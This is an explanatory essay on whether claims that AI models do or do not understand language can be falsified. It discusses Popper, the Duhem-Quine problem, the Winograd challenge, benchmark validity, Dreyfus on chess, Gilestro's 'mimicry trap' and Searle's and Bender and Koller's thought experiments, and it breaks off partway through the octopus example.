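# Falsifiability of claims about AI capabilities, and when a contrary benchmark result should change a researcher's mind

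## What is claimed about AI models and what could count against it

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper made this idea central to his account of science in the 1930s, and people who argue about artificial intelligence now use it to criticise one another's claims. Most of their arguments concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting missing or next words in enormous collections of text. Researchers disagree about what these models can do, and more sharply about whether they understand anything. Each side suspects the other of holding views that no evidence could change.

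In a typical dispute, a researcher claims that models do not understand language. A model then passes a test that most people in the field thought impossible without understanding. The researcher sees the result and still makes the same claim.

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test built from pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. One example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," where the program must decide what "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. People get this right without noticing any ambiguity, and it seemed at the time that a program would need to know something about objects and containers to do the same. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern offered the test as an alternative to the Turing Test, in which a machine has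 to pass for a human in conversation. In a 2016 competition based on the challenge, the best of six programs scored 58%. By November 2019 a language model had reached 90% on the standard set of 273 sentences, close to the 92% that people had scored on part of the same set.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) accepted AI models' scores on the test but did not accept that the models had common sense. They concluded that the test had been the wrong proxy for it. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped to create the test, and Vid Kocijan, as a graduate student, had built the first system to do much better than chance on it.

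The designers' change of mind could be stubbornness, since they had reasoned that any program scoring reliably above chance must have achieved some significant understanding, and they gave this up only after programs had done it. It could also be good judgement, because other people had foreseen the problem. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist, wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would attract clever brute-force tricks and not advance understanding. At a conference in 2012, when the designers did not yet have a result to explain away, Craig Boutilier asked them whether a pass would, on its own, convince them that a system was intelligent.

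A researcher who keeps the same verdict about a model after its benchmark score rises may have good reason to, or may be ignoring contrary evidence. To tell which, one has to know exactly what the researcher claimed and what else had to be true for the test to bear on that claim.

### Benchmarks and what they measure

The Winograd sentences are a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Making a benchmark requires operationalisation, which means turning a vague claim into a test with a measurable outcome. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Models answer word problems of the kind children get at school, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one.

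Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A high score on GSM8K might be evidence of mathematical reasoning, or of something narrower, such as familiarity with school word problems. Researchers can't measure mathematical reasoning directly, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from psychology. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and the pattern of scores should distinguish that ability from others.

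Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model trained on these questions may be recalling answers, in which case its score is weak evidence of how well it would answer new questions of the same kind.

These problems are common. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53% had some evidence of construct validity. Most had a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. So a researcher who dismisses a score by saying "that test doesn't measure understanding" may well be identifying a problem that the test's makers left unresolved. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

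### Four kinds of claim

"Models don't understand language" can express at least four claims, and different things would count against each. Some are capability claims, about whether a model can do a stated kind of task. Others are understanding claims, about whether a model grasps meaning, beyond performing such tasks.

The simplest claim about an AI model is that it cannot do a named task today. In 2016, no program could resolve Winograd sentences much better than chance. By the end of 2019 this was no longer true, and one score was enough to show it. Such a claim needs a date and a definite system. In their 2026 review *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish a trained model on its own from the same model with access to tools, the internet or a human's guidance. If a model multiplies correctly with a calculator, that does not refute the claim that it cannot multiply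 unaided. Similarly, a new model's success does not refute an old claim about an older model.

A bolder claim is that a whole kind of model will never reach a certain level of ability. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, quote the philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long it is trained. A single such system that did approximate human intelligence would refute the claim. A model trained on images as well as text would not, because the claim covers only systems trained on language alone. Until someone defines "approximate", the two sides may also disagree about whether a system has refuted it.

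Other claims are about how a model gets its answers. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model reads a short argument and picks which of two statements is consistent with it. BERT, an early language model from Google, did nearly as well as people. One research group noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer, and suspected that BERT was relying on these words instead of following the arguments. When the group changed the questions so that the words no longer helped, BERT's score dropped to roughly what guessing would give. If the score had held up, that would have been evidence against the group's explanation.

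An invented example from Chen and colleagues shows why the group would have learned very little from a higher score on the old questions. Two systems predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of real measurements and gets 83% of the test items right. EQUATION computes the distance as d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, and gets only 76% because the formula ignores air resistance. But only EQUATION can answer when the time is not in the table. Evidence against a claim about inner process usually comes from a changed set of questions or from inside the model.

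Someone may hold that models lack understanding by definition. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on form, that is, on words without the things they refer to or the intentions they express, "has a priori no way to learn meaning". Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, calls this type of view "axiomatic rejection" and points out that if a model cannot understand by definition, any test of understanding it passes must be a bad test. No test score can refute such a claim, but an argument that the definition is mistaken could. Evidence that a particular model had more than form to learn from would show that the claim doesn't apply to that model. Scholars disagree about whether it is a fault in a claim about meaning that no score can refute it.

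Much of the bad feeling in these debates comes from people switching from one claim to another. A researcher says that no model can do some task, a model does it, and the researcher replies that it did so in the wrong way. That reply is fair if the researcher held from the start that the method mattered. If that requirement appeared only after the result, critics call it moving the goalposts, which means replacing a criterion with a harder one after the first has been met, without changing the verdict. Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder criteria, such as reading a long document and giving free-form answers to questions about it. Whether they were moving the goalposts or had learned from the result depends on how good their reasons were for dropping the old criterion.

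### Popper on falsifiability

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper came to the idea of falsifiability in Vienna in 1919 by comparing Einstein with Freud and Adler. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies. This was improbable by the physics of the day, and Arthur Eddington's observations that year could have shown it to be false. Freud's and Adler's theories, by contrast, could accommodate any human behaviour. Popper considered this their central weakness, though their followers saw it as a strength.

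Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must prohibit some possible reports of observation, which he called its potential falsifiers. His criterion rests on a logical asymmetry, since no number of observations can prove a statement about all cases, but one counterexample refutes it. "No system trained on language alone will ever do X" is a statement about all cases, so in principle one such system that does X could refute it. Without a deadline, no number of failures can refute "Some system will one day do X", because another system might still succeed.

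People who invoke Popper to criticize a claim often leave out two parts of his view. First, he thought unfalsifiable statements could still have meaning and value. Psychoanalysis, for him, might well contain truths, and a claim that nobody can test now may become testable when someone states it more precisely or invents a better instrument. Second, he distinguished the logic of refutation from its practice. Observations can be mistaken, so in practice a single contrary result is never enough to overturn a theory, and scientists often keep a theory for years alongside results that do not fit. He objected to rescuing a theory by adding assumptions that did nothing except make it agree with the facts. On his account, Marxism's defenders did this after its original predictions failed.

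### The Duhem-Quine problem

Suppose someone claims that a model can multiply four-digit numbers. A tester gives it fifty such multiplications and it gets ten right. This looks like a refutation, but the claim alone never implied a high score. It did so only together with some auxiliary assumptions, things that must also be true for a test result to bear on the claim. The prompt has to have made clear what was wanted. The model needs room to write out intermediate steps, if it works that way. The scoring program must recognise a correct answer when it gets one. Write H for the claim, A₁ to Aₙ for the assumptions and O for the high score. The reasoning then runs:

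- If H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ are all true, then O.
- O did not happen.
- Therefore at least one of H, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ is false.

Logic alone can't settle whether the model is unable to multiply or the prompt was bad. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in physics at the start of the twentieth century. He wrote that a failed prediction shows there is an error somewhere, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that a person can keep any belief "come what may" by making large enough changes to their other beliefs.

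The tester can also test the assumptions. They can reword the same multiplications, since models are sensitive to small changes in phrasing. They can also ask the model to copy an eight-digit number in the required format. If it can't, the format is at least part of the problem. Bean and colleagues recommend checks of this sort. They found that 21% of benchmarks require structured formats that can themselves be hard for models, and that 81% rely at least partly on exact matching, where a correct product with a stray comma could be marked wrong. If the model still fails after these checks, its failures are harder to explain unless H is false. A success needs checking too, because a model that gets all fifty right may have seen those multiplications in training. The tester can check for this by changing the digits.

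When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Mercury's orbit went unexplained until Einstein. Proposing an unseen planet was reasonable both times, though only the first proposal held up when astronomers checked it. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan objects to those who conclude from Duhem's problem that evidence settles nothing. He argues that they confuse what is logically possible with what is reasonable, since being able to save a hypothesis does not make it sensible to do so. The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a more exact approach, which is to judge a whole series of rescues together. For a single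 result, the strength of the evidence can be measured with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if a claim is true than if it is false.

The designers of the Winograd challenge assumed that resolving its pronouns required common sense. When programs resolved them, the designers dropped that assumption rather than conclude that the programs had common sense. They had some independent support for this. Kocijan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yanai Elazar and others, which attributed the high scores to lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and leakage from the training data. When Elazar's group corrected for these, the scores fell significantly. This makes the designers' revision more like the proposal of Neptune, which was later observed, than that of Vulcan, which never was. But Kocijan and colleagues note that the study looked at systems with supervised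 training, which learn from labelled examples, and does not address the later successes of models without it.

One of Kocijan's co-authors, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, was in a similar position in October 2026, when OpenAI released a broad range of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system could be a real step towards artificial general intelligence, or it could be a clever use of synthetic training data and of Lean, a program that checks proofs, that would not extend beyond mathematics. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the architecture, the failure rate or the training. The results refute the claim that AI cannot produce new mathematics. But Marcus was asking whether the ability is general, and for that question the missing details are auxiliary assumptions. Withholding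 judgement because they are missing is reasonable as long as some possible set of details would be enough to reach one.

### The 2022 survey

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software. The survey, run in May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, asked respondents whether they agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer give the number of respondents as 480, which is how many people completed the survey. The published percentages cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years,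 about 5% of everyone who met that condition.

The respondents knew they were divided, guessing on average that 49% of their colleagues would agree. Agreement was higher among men (58%) than women (37%), and higher in the United States (61%) than in Europe (31%). Overall agreement rose to 67% if the model could also learn from images and other kinds of data.

It is harder to tell what the respondents disagreed about, because Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. Many complained about this, though no more than 5% called the question ill-posed. Some people may therefore have rejected the statement because of how they define "understand", and others because of what they expect training on text to achieve. Failures also cannot refute the statement, since the claim is only that some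 model could understand language, given enough data and computing power.

On another survey item, only 36% agreed that researchers could, in principle, evaluate how far a model understands language by tracking its performance on text-only benchmarks. Presumably, most of the rest thought no score on such a benchmark could settle the earlier question, which had split the field in half.

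## The argument that some denials of AI understanding cannot be refuted by any result

Researchers who reject text benchmarks as a measure of understanding may still accept other evidence, such as a study of a model's internal workings. But almost since the first electronic computers were built, critics of AI scepticism have made the more serious accusation that no evidence would change some sceptics' minds.

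### Turing and the AI effect

Alan Turing (1950), the British mathematician who proposed the Turing Test, also answered the objections he expected to the idea of a thinking machine. He called one group "arguments from various disabilities". The objector grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but says that no machine will ever do X. The suggestions for X included having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly and enjoying strawberries and cream. Turing thought that people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and short of memory. If the objection rests only on that generalisation, a better machine would answer it.

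Turing noticed an objection that no better machine could overcome. When someone explains how a machine could do X, the objector is unimpressed because the method, "whatever it may be, for it must be mechanical", seems rather base. Machines do everything by some mechanical method, so if that disqualifies the result, the objector can reject any X a machine achieves. Turing expected the same response to his reply to the claim that machines never surprise anyone. He wrote that machines often surprised him, but that his critic would probably attribute this to a creative act in Turing's own mind.

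Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up the pattern in a sentence usually quoted as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler writes in his *CV* that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation could describe a harmless habit in which a solved problem is relabeled as ordinary software and researchers move on to the next one. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described this habit in *Machines Who Think*, and others named it the AI effect. Tesler's own version was about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence. Those people have to find another name for whatever a machine or an animal manages to do. If "intelligence" is used this way, "no machine is intelligent" stays true whatever machines do.

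However, the AI effect is weak evidence against any particular sceptic, because the people who once said chess required intelligence may not be the ones who later denied it. To show that someone changed a criterion to keep the same conclusion, one needs that person's own statements from before and after the result.

### What Hubert Dreyfus claimed about chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Eight years later, the MIT philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, that a ten-year-old novice had beaten the program Simon helped to write. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", he added (Dreyfus, 1965).

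In 1967 the AI researcher Seymour Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack, a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves with no comment except his phrase about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that this misrepresented him, because he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction.

Dreyfus was right about the sentence, which is in the present tense and was true when he wrote it. In a later book he added the date, writing that in 1965 no available program could beat an amateur, according to *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017). Others had made his view sound stronger than it was. A magazine item from the time, reprinted in Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game*, listed Simon's predictions and said that Dreyfus's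 paper "says computers can't, and won't". The paper was milder about chess, which Dreyfus put in a class of activities that digital computers could simulate "to only a small extent".

Still, Dreyfus's defence left out most of his own argument. He wrote that a program can look far enough ahead to play checkers well, but that the possibilities in chess multiply too quickly. People cope, he said, by first noticing which part of the board looks interesting and only then working through the moves. He argued that a digital program needs explicit definitions of things like danger. If the definitions leave out the wider position, "the machine's play will be crude". If they are meant to cover everything, the program will loop and be unable to play at all. He concluded that significant progress on tasks like this "must await computers of an entirely different sort", a prediction that good enough play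 by a digital computer would refute.

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, asked whether Greenblatt's chess program counted as a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, because it merely played creditable tournament chess, then he was only denying that computers would be superhuman, and he had no grounds for calling researchers deluded when they hoped for ordinary human competence. If he said yes and admitted a mistake about chess, then his way of finding the limits of computers had given a wrong answer, and nobody could tell which of its other answers to trust. Papert also complained that Dreyfus announced stagnation in the field without saying how much progress would refute him.

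Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, was more definite. He admitted that MacHack had beaten him, "a rank amateur", and had won a few tournament games. But it had then stopped improving, and computers were at best class C amateurs, which he said was what one would expect given the limits of digital machines. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer, defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Some critics replied that it had relied on brute force. Dreyfus could not consistently give that reply, because he had said that searching through moves would not be enough.

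Dreyfus, the best-known early sceptic, made a claim that a result could refute, and one eventually did. He had been right, though, that Simon's ten-year forecast would fail. In 1965 he complained that his opponents could not be refuted, since any line of research with an early success "can always be justified". Anthony Oettinger, the Harvard computer scientist who wrote the preface to Dreyfus's 1972 book, thought that new evidence might one day corroborate or destroy either side's position.

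### The mimicry trap

Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London who studies insects, gives the fullest recent version of this argument in *The Mimicry Trap* (2026). He argues that some denials of machine intelligence have the same structure as older denials about animals and people. He defines intelligence functionally, as the capacity to achieve goals through flexible behaviour in a wide range of environments, especially new ones, and sets consciousness aside.

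The trap has three elements. Someone is already convinced that a certain kind of thing cannot have some mental capacity. The thing then behaves in a way that would count as evidence of the capacity in anyone else. The person keeps the original view by redescribing the behaviour as imitation, simulation, contamination or surface pattern-matching. When GPT-4 passed the American bar exam, for example, several commentators accepted the score but denied that it was evidence of legal reasoning. Each element can be reasonable on its own, and the commentators may have been right about the exam. Gilestro calls it a trap only when the redescription would work equally well on every possible result.

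Gilestro's clearest case is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished neoclassical poetry in her teens. In 1772 printers refused to believe she had written it, and eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her before signing a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet". Jefferson did not say what quality a better poem would have had. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the argument, and that nothing in debates about AI is comparable to the wrong done to enslaved people.

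He offers seven tests for recognising the trap. Failing any one of the structural tests is enough to diagnose it, but failing a symptomatic test counts only when someone makes the same move against every result.

| Kind | Test | How a sceptic fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Falsifiability | Can name no evidence that would change the verdict |
| Structural | Invisible absence | Says that something unobservable is missing, although the behaviour matches that of intelligent beings |
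| Structural | Ontological precedence | Derives the verdict from what the system is, whatever it does |
| Symptomatic | Consistency | Would not hold humans to the same standard |
| Symptomatic | Goal-post | Changes the criterion after a system has met it |
| Symptomatic | Mechanism | Objects to how the system performs and ignores what it achieves |
| Symptomatic | Contamination | Treats learning from data as disqualifying in a machine but not in a person |

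Evaluators need to guard against contamination by keeping test questions out of the training data or writing new ones. But Gilestro objects to people who answer every success with "it was in the training data" and never say what check would satisfy them. He points out that human mathematicians also learned from earlier problems.

A very common argument, that language models merely predict the next word and so cannot reason, fails the mechanism test. Gilestro replies that brains, at the lowest level, merely pass electrical and chemical signals between cells, yet nobody concludes that people cannot reason. What a system was trained to do does not settle what it had to develop to do it. He also imagines the same language model arriving on an alien probe, with nothing known about how it was built, and suspects that many people would then think it more likely to be intelligent. He concedes that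 a system's history is evidence about what it is, but a sceptic who lets that history outweigh any amount of evidence about behaviour and inner workings fails the test of ontological precedence.

The "invisible absence" test rests on a piece of probability theory. Let E be the hidden ingredient that a sceptic says real intelligence requires, and let D be all the evidence anyone could gather about a system's behaviour and internal workings. Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives

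P(E | D) / P(not E | D) = [P(D | E) / P(D | not E)] × P(E) / P(not E)

The term in square brackets is the likelihood ratio. If E makes no difference to anything observable, D is equally probable with or without it, so the ratio is 1 and the evidence leaves the odds unchanged. Gilestro concludes that such an ingredient serves only to preserve a verdict, and he would remove it under Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not assume more entities than one needs. He does not object to unseen things that have observable effects, such as dark matter, which changes how light bends.

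The mathematics is right, but someone convinced that a chatbot has the hidden ingredient is just as immune to evidence as someone convinced that it doesn't. Gilestro settles the question with a functional definition of understanding, which leaves nothing to argue about once the behaviour and the mechanism are known. A sceptic who thinks that "understanding" means something more will not accept that definition, and the equation gives them no reason to.

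### The same dispute about animals

Researchers who study animal minds have argued over similar questions for decades. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" in 1999 for ruling out humanlike mental traits in animals, however they behave. The philosopher Cameron Buckner added "anthropofabulation" in 2013, for judging animals against an inflated picture of what humans do. People rely heavily on rules of thumb and pattern-matching, so if a test of "real" reasoning excludes those, many people would fail it on an ordinary day.

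Gilestro gives an example close to his own work, and declares his professional interest in it. A bee's brain has about a million neurons, and many scientists thought this too few for anything beyond reflexes. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues let bumblebees watch a demonstrator move a ball to a target for a reward of sugar water. The observers learned to do it too. When tested without the demonstrator, they rolled the closest ball, although they had seen the demonstrator move one further away.

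If the bees had simply been copying, they should have gone for the distant ball. The experiment therefore counts against "mere imitation", and it can do so because its designers worked out what imitation predicts. There are still simpler explanations than insight. For example, the bees might have learned that a ball on the target means sugar, and then used the nearest ball to save effort. Researchers could test this explanation too, perhaps by making the nearest ball useless. According to Gilestro, though, the usual response to findings like this has been that insects are reflexive and any flexibility is only apparent, which predicts nothing in particular.

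The animal cases also cause a problem for his argument. He says that sceptics about crows retreated from one criterion to another, from instinct to conditioned reflex and onwards, and he classes their position as clearly unfalsifiable. Yet he also says that scientists now broadly accept that crows can reason about causes, after decades of experiments with hooked tools and bent wire. If those experiments changed scientists' minds, at least some of the sceptics were open to evidence but slow to accept it. During a dispute, it may be very hard to tell a stubborn position from one that nothing could refute.

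### The concession test

For sorting one from the other, Gilestro proposes what he calls the concession test. The sceptic imagines that the progress of the past five years continues, until language models match or exceed human experts at mathematics, at reading other people's minds, at judging their own reliability and at problems unlike any in their training. At what point would the sceptic agree that this was no longer mimicry? An acceptable answer must meet three conditions:

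- **Operational.** Someone could in principle run the test and measure the outcome. "Genuine understanding" is not an answer.
- **Consistent.** The same result would count as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal.
- **Specified in advance.** The sceptic fixes the criterion before the evidence arrives and agrees to change the verdict if a system meets it.

One can try this on a statement Turing quoted. In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and also know that it had written it. Jefferson would not accept signals of pleasure or grief as enough, because a machine could produce them artificially.

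Jefferson set his criterion before any machine could write a sonnet worth reading. The sonnet requirement can be tested, because editors could judge a mix of human and machine poems without knowing which were which. But Jefferson also required that the machine write "because of thoughts and emotions felt". He gave no way to check this, and he ruled out the obvious one by dismissing outward signals. Dismissing them also makes the criterion inconsistent, because readers have only outward signs that a human poet felt anything. As Turing observed, a person who refuses all such signs can be sure only of their own mind.

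Turing suggested a way to test such denials. Examiners already use oral examinations to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner asking a sonnet-writing machine whether it could have compared someone to a spring day instead of a summer's day. The machine replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Such an examination can easily be made into a measurement. Examiners question poets and a machine about sonnets they have just written, without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if its answers earn marks as high as the poets'. This criterion is operational, applies equally to humans and machines, and can be agreed on beforehand.

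Turing thought Jefferson would probably accept something of this kind. If so, Jefferson passes the concession test. If he still said the machine was merely signalling, he would fail it as a sceptic about intelligence. He might reply that he had meant feeling all along, and Gilestro, who leaves consciousness out of his argument, would not object. But then the sonnet was never Jefferson's criterion, and a machine that writes a good one has not failed any test he set.

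Present-day statements often have the same two parts. Tech Policy Press's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* describes intelligence as "an inner state that makes discernment possible", and argues that refusing to call language models intelligent is more than stubbornness. This definition leaves some room for evidence. If the inner state makes discernment possible, discernment is some evidence of the inner state, unless another process could produce it just as well. Someone who holds this view can pass the concession test by saying what kind of discernment they mean and how they would recognise the other process.

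### Good reasons for failing the tests

A sceptic who changes a criterion may have learned something from the result. Dreyfus's opponents also did this. Papert admired Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which had beaten a former Connecticut champion, and thought its great scientific value lay in showing that a very simple procedure can sometimes match the "intuitive" human mind. He concluded that good checkers doesn't require intuition, rather than that the program had it. People now complain about this kind of inference as the "AI effect", but Papert's was sound because anyone could inspect the program and see how little it did. The designers of the Winograd challenge could likewise point to specific flaws in their test when they gave it up. A new criterion is more suspicious when the only objection to the old one is that a machine met it.

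People who complain about moved goalposts also tend to treat critics with different views as one group. In one study that Gilestro cites, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, no different from chance, and a later model did better. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes three groups: those who think that language models have passed the Turing Test and so show intelligence, those who think the models have passed without being intelligent, and those who think the models have not passed. The accusation of changing the rules is fair only against people in the second group who once said that passing would be enough. Many philosophers had denied that the test was sufficient long before any program did well on it, as Gilestro acknowledges.

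The concession test has its own weakness, because it asks sceptics to name the point at which they would concede, and many reasonable people couldn't. Suppose a sceptic gives odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% probability) that a model can reason about cause and effect. Three independent results then come in, each twice as probable if the model can do this as if it can't. The odds double three times, to 8 to 9, which raises the probability to about 47%. No single result was decisive, and the sceptic might not have thought of any of the experiments beforehand, but the evidence has clearly raised their estimate. Gilestro treats behaviour and inner workings as evidence that shifts a probability, so his demand for a threshold is stricter than his own account of evidence requires. It would be fairer to ask sceptics which results would raise their estimate at all, and roughly by how much, and to treat a failure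 to answer as a serious problem for their position.

Gilestro also leaves more room for doubt than his title suggests. A sceptic may accept everything that models can do and still ask whether their words have grounding, a connection to the world through perception and action. He considers that question relevant and unsettled, and thinks that training on images and other data could bear on it. He also considers it legitimate to doubt that models have agency, since a bare language model has no goals that last from one conversation to the next, and to question whether benchmarks reward fluency and test-taking skill. He rejects these doubts only when they take a form that no system or measurement could ever answer. He treats the views that meaning requires a body or participation in social life as outside his argument.

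With these allowances, the charge of unfalsifiability applies to far fewer people, and some of Gilestro's verdicts look too harsh. One concerns a 2025 study in which Edoardo Loru and colleagues asked six language models and a group of non-experts to judge the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97% of the time, while the people did no better than chance. Loru's group nevertheless called the models' performance an illusion of knowledge, arguing that the models relied on associations between words instead of reasoning about context. Gilestro is right that this looks like a double standard. But he also calls the position unfalsifiable, when by his own description it is a testable claim about how the models reach their answers. Researchers could remove the words that give a source away, or add a trustworthy outlet's vocabulary to a fabricated story, and see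 whether the models' judgements stay accurate. If they did, Loru's group would have to find another explanation or withdraw the claim.

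## The argument that understanding is a conceptual question benchmarks cannot answer

Loru's group made a claim about how models reach their answers, which an experiment could show to be wrong. Some people who deny that AI models understand language instead derive that conclusion from an account of what understanding is and a premise about what a language model is. Their argument is conceptual, so it isn't a flaw that no test score could refute the conclusion, just as no measurement could refute the theorem that there is no largest prime number. Anyone who rejects the argument can try to show that a premise is false or that the conclusion doesn't follow.

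The comparison is generous, because nobody has proved anything about understanding as rigorously as a theorem, but it correctly identifies what is in dispute. Gilestro's test of "ontological precedence" counts against anyone who decides whether a system understands from what the system is, and all the arguments below do this to some degree. Whether that is a fault depends on the premises, and on whether the person also uses the conclusion to predict what models will be unable to do.

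### Searle's Chinese Room

The American philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument of this kind in 1980. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes out the ones the rulebook prescribes. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he still does not understand any Chinese.

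Searle was attacking the view, which he called "strong AI", that running the right program is enough for understanding. In the form he later gave it, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer program works only on the form of symbols.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Working on the form of symbols is not enough to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

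The room is meant to support step 3. Searle does everything a computer running the program would do, and no understanding results. A better benchmark score does not weaken this argument, because Searle grants perfect answers from the start. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does, but he objected to the idea that a program alone could be enough.

The usual response is the systems reply, which Searle discussed in his original article. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the symbols, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Searle's critics replied that the man would be running a second system whose states he cannot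 notice, so his ignorance of Chinese does not show that the second system lacks understanding.

Gilestro supports the critics with his comparison to the brain, in which no single neuron understands anything. This is a good objection to inferring anything about the room from the man inside it, but it doesn't show that the room understands. It removes the support for step 3 without refuting it, and a reader who found step 3 obvious before hearing about the room will probably still find it obvious.

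### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour and store them as a branching tree. When the examiner types a remark, the machine finds the matching branch and types the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing Test, but the programmers did all the thinking in advance. Block concluded that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence, because the process that produces it also matters.

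The obvious reply is that nobody could build this machine. If the examiner can choose from 1,000 sensible remarks at each of twenty turns, the tree needs 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ paths, roughly ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Gilestro infers that any system people can build that passes a demanding test must be doing something more interesting than looking up answers. He points out that Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text took up perhaps 4 to 15 terabytes. The model is therefore too small to contain its training data, although it can still have memorised particular passages and test questions.

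Block could accept all of this, because he needed the machine only to be conceivable. One conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as good conversation. Under his argument, whether a real model is intelligent depends on its inner process, which researchers can investigate, so he leaves more room for evidence than Searle does. And because the full lookup table is impossible to build, good conversation is decent evidence of intelligence in practice, even if it could never define it.

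### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, directed a related argument at language models in particular ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding). They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. Each pair (e, i) joins an expression to an intent that it can evoke, and to understand e is to get from e to i. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window.

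Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. Its training data contain many linguistic expressions but none of the communicative intents behind them. Bender and Koller argue that no amount of this data carries enough information to learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and intents.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) uses a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at statistics, and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

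O handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but has noticed how B usually responded to similar messages, and replies "Cool idea, great job!" A finds this meaningful, but only because A assumes that someone meant something by it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon, but O cannot provide it.

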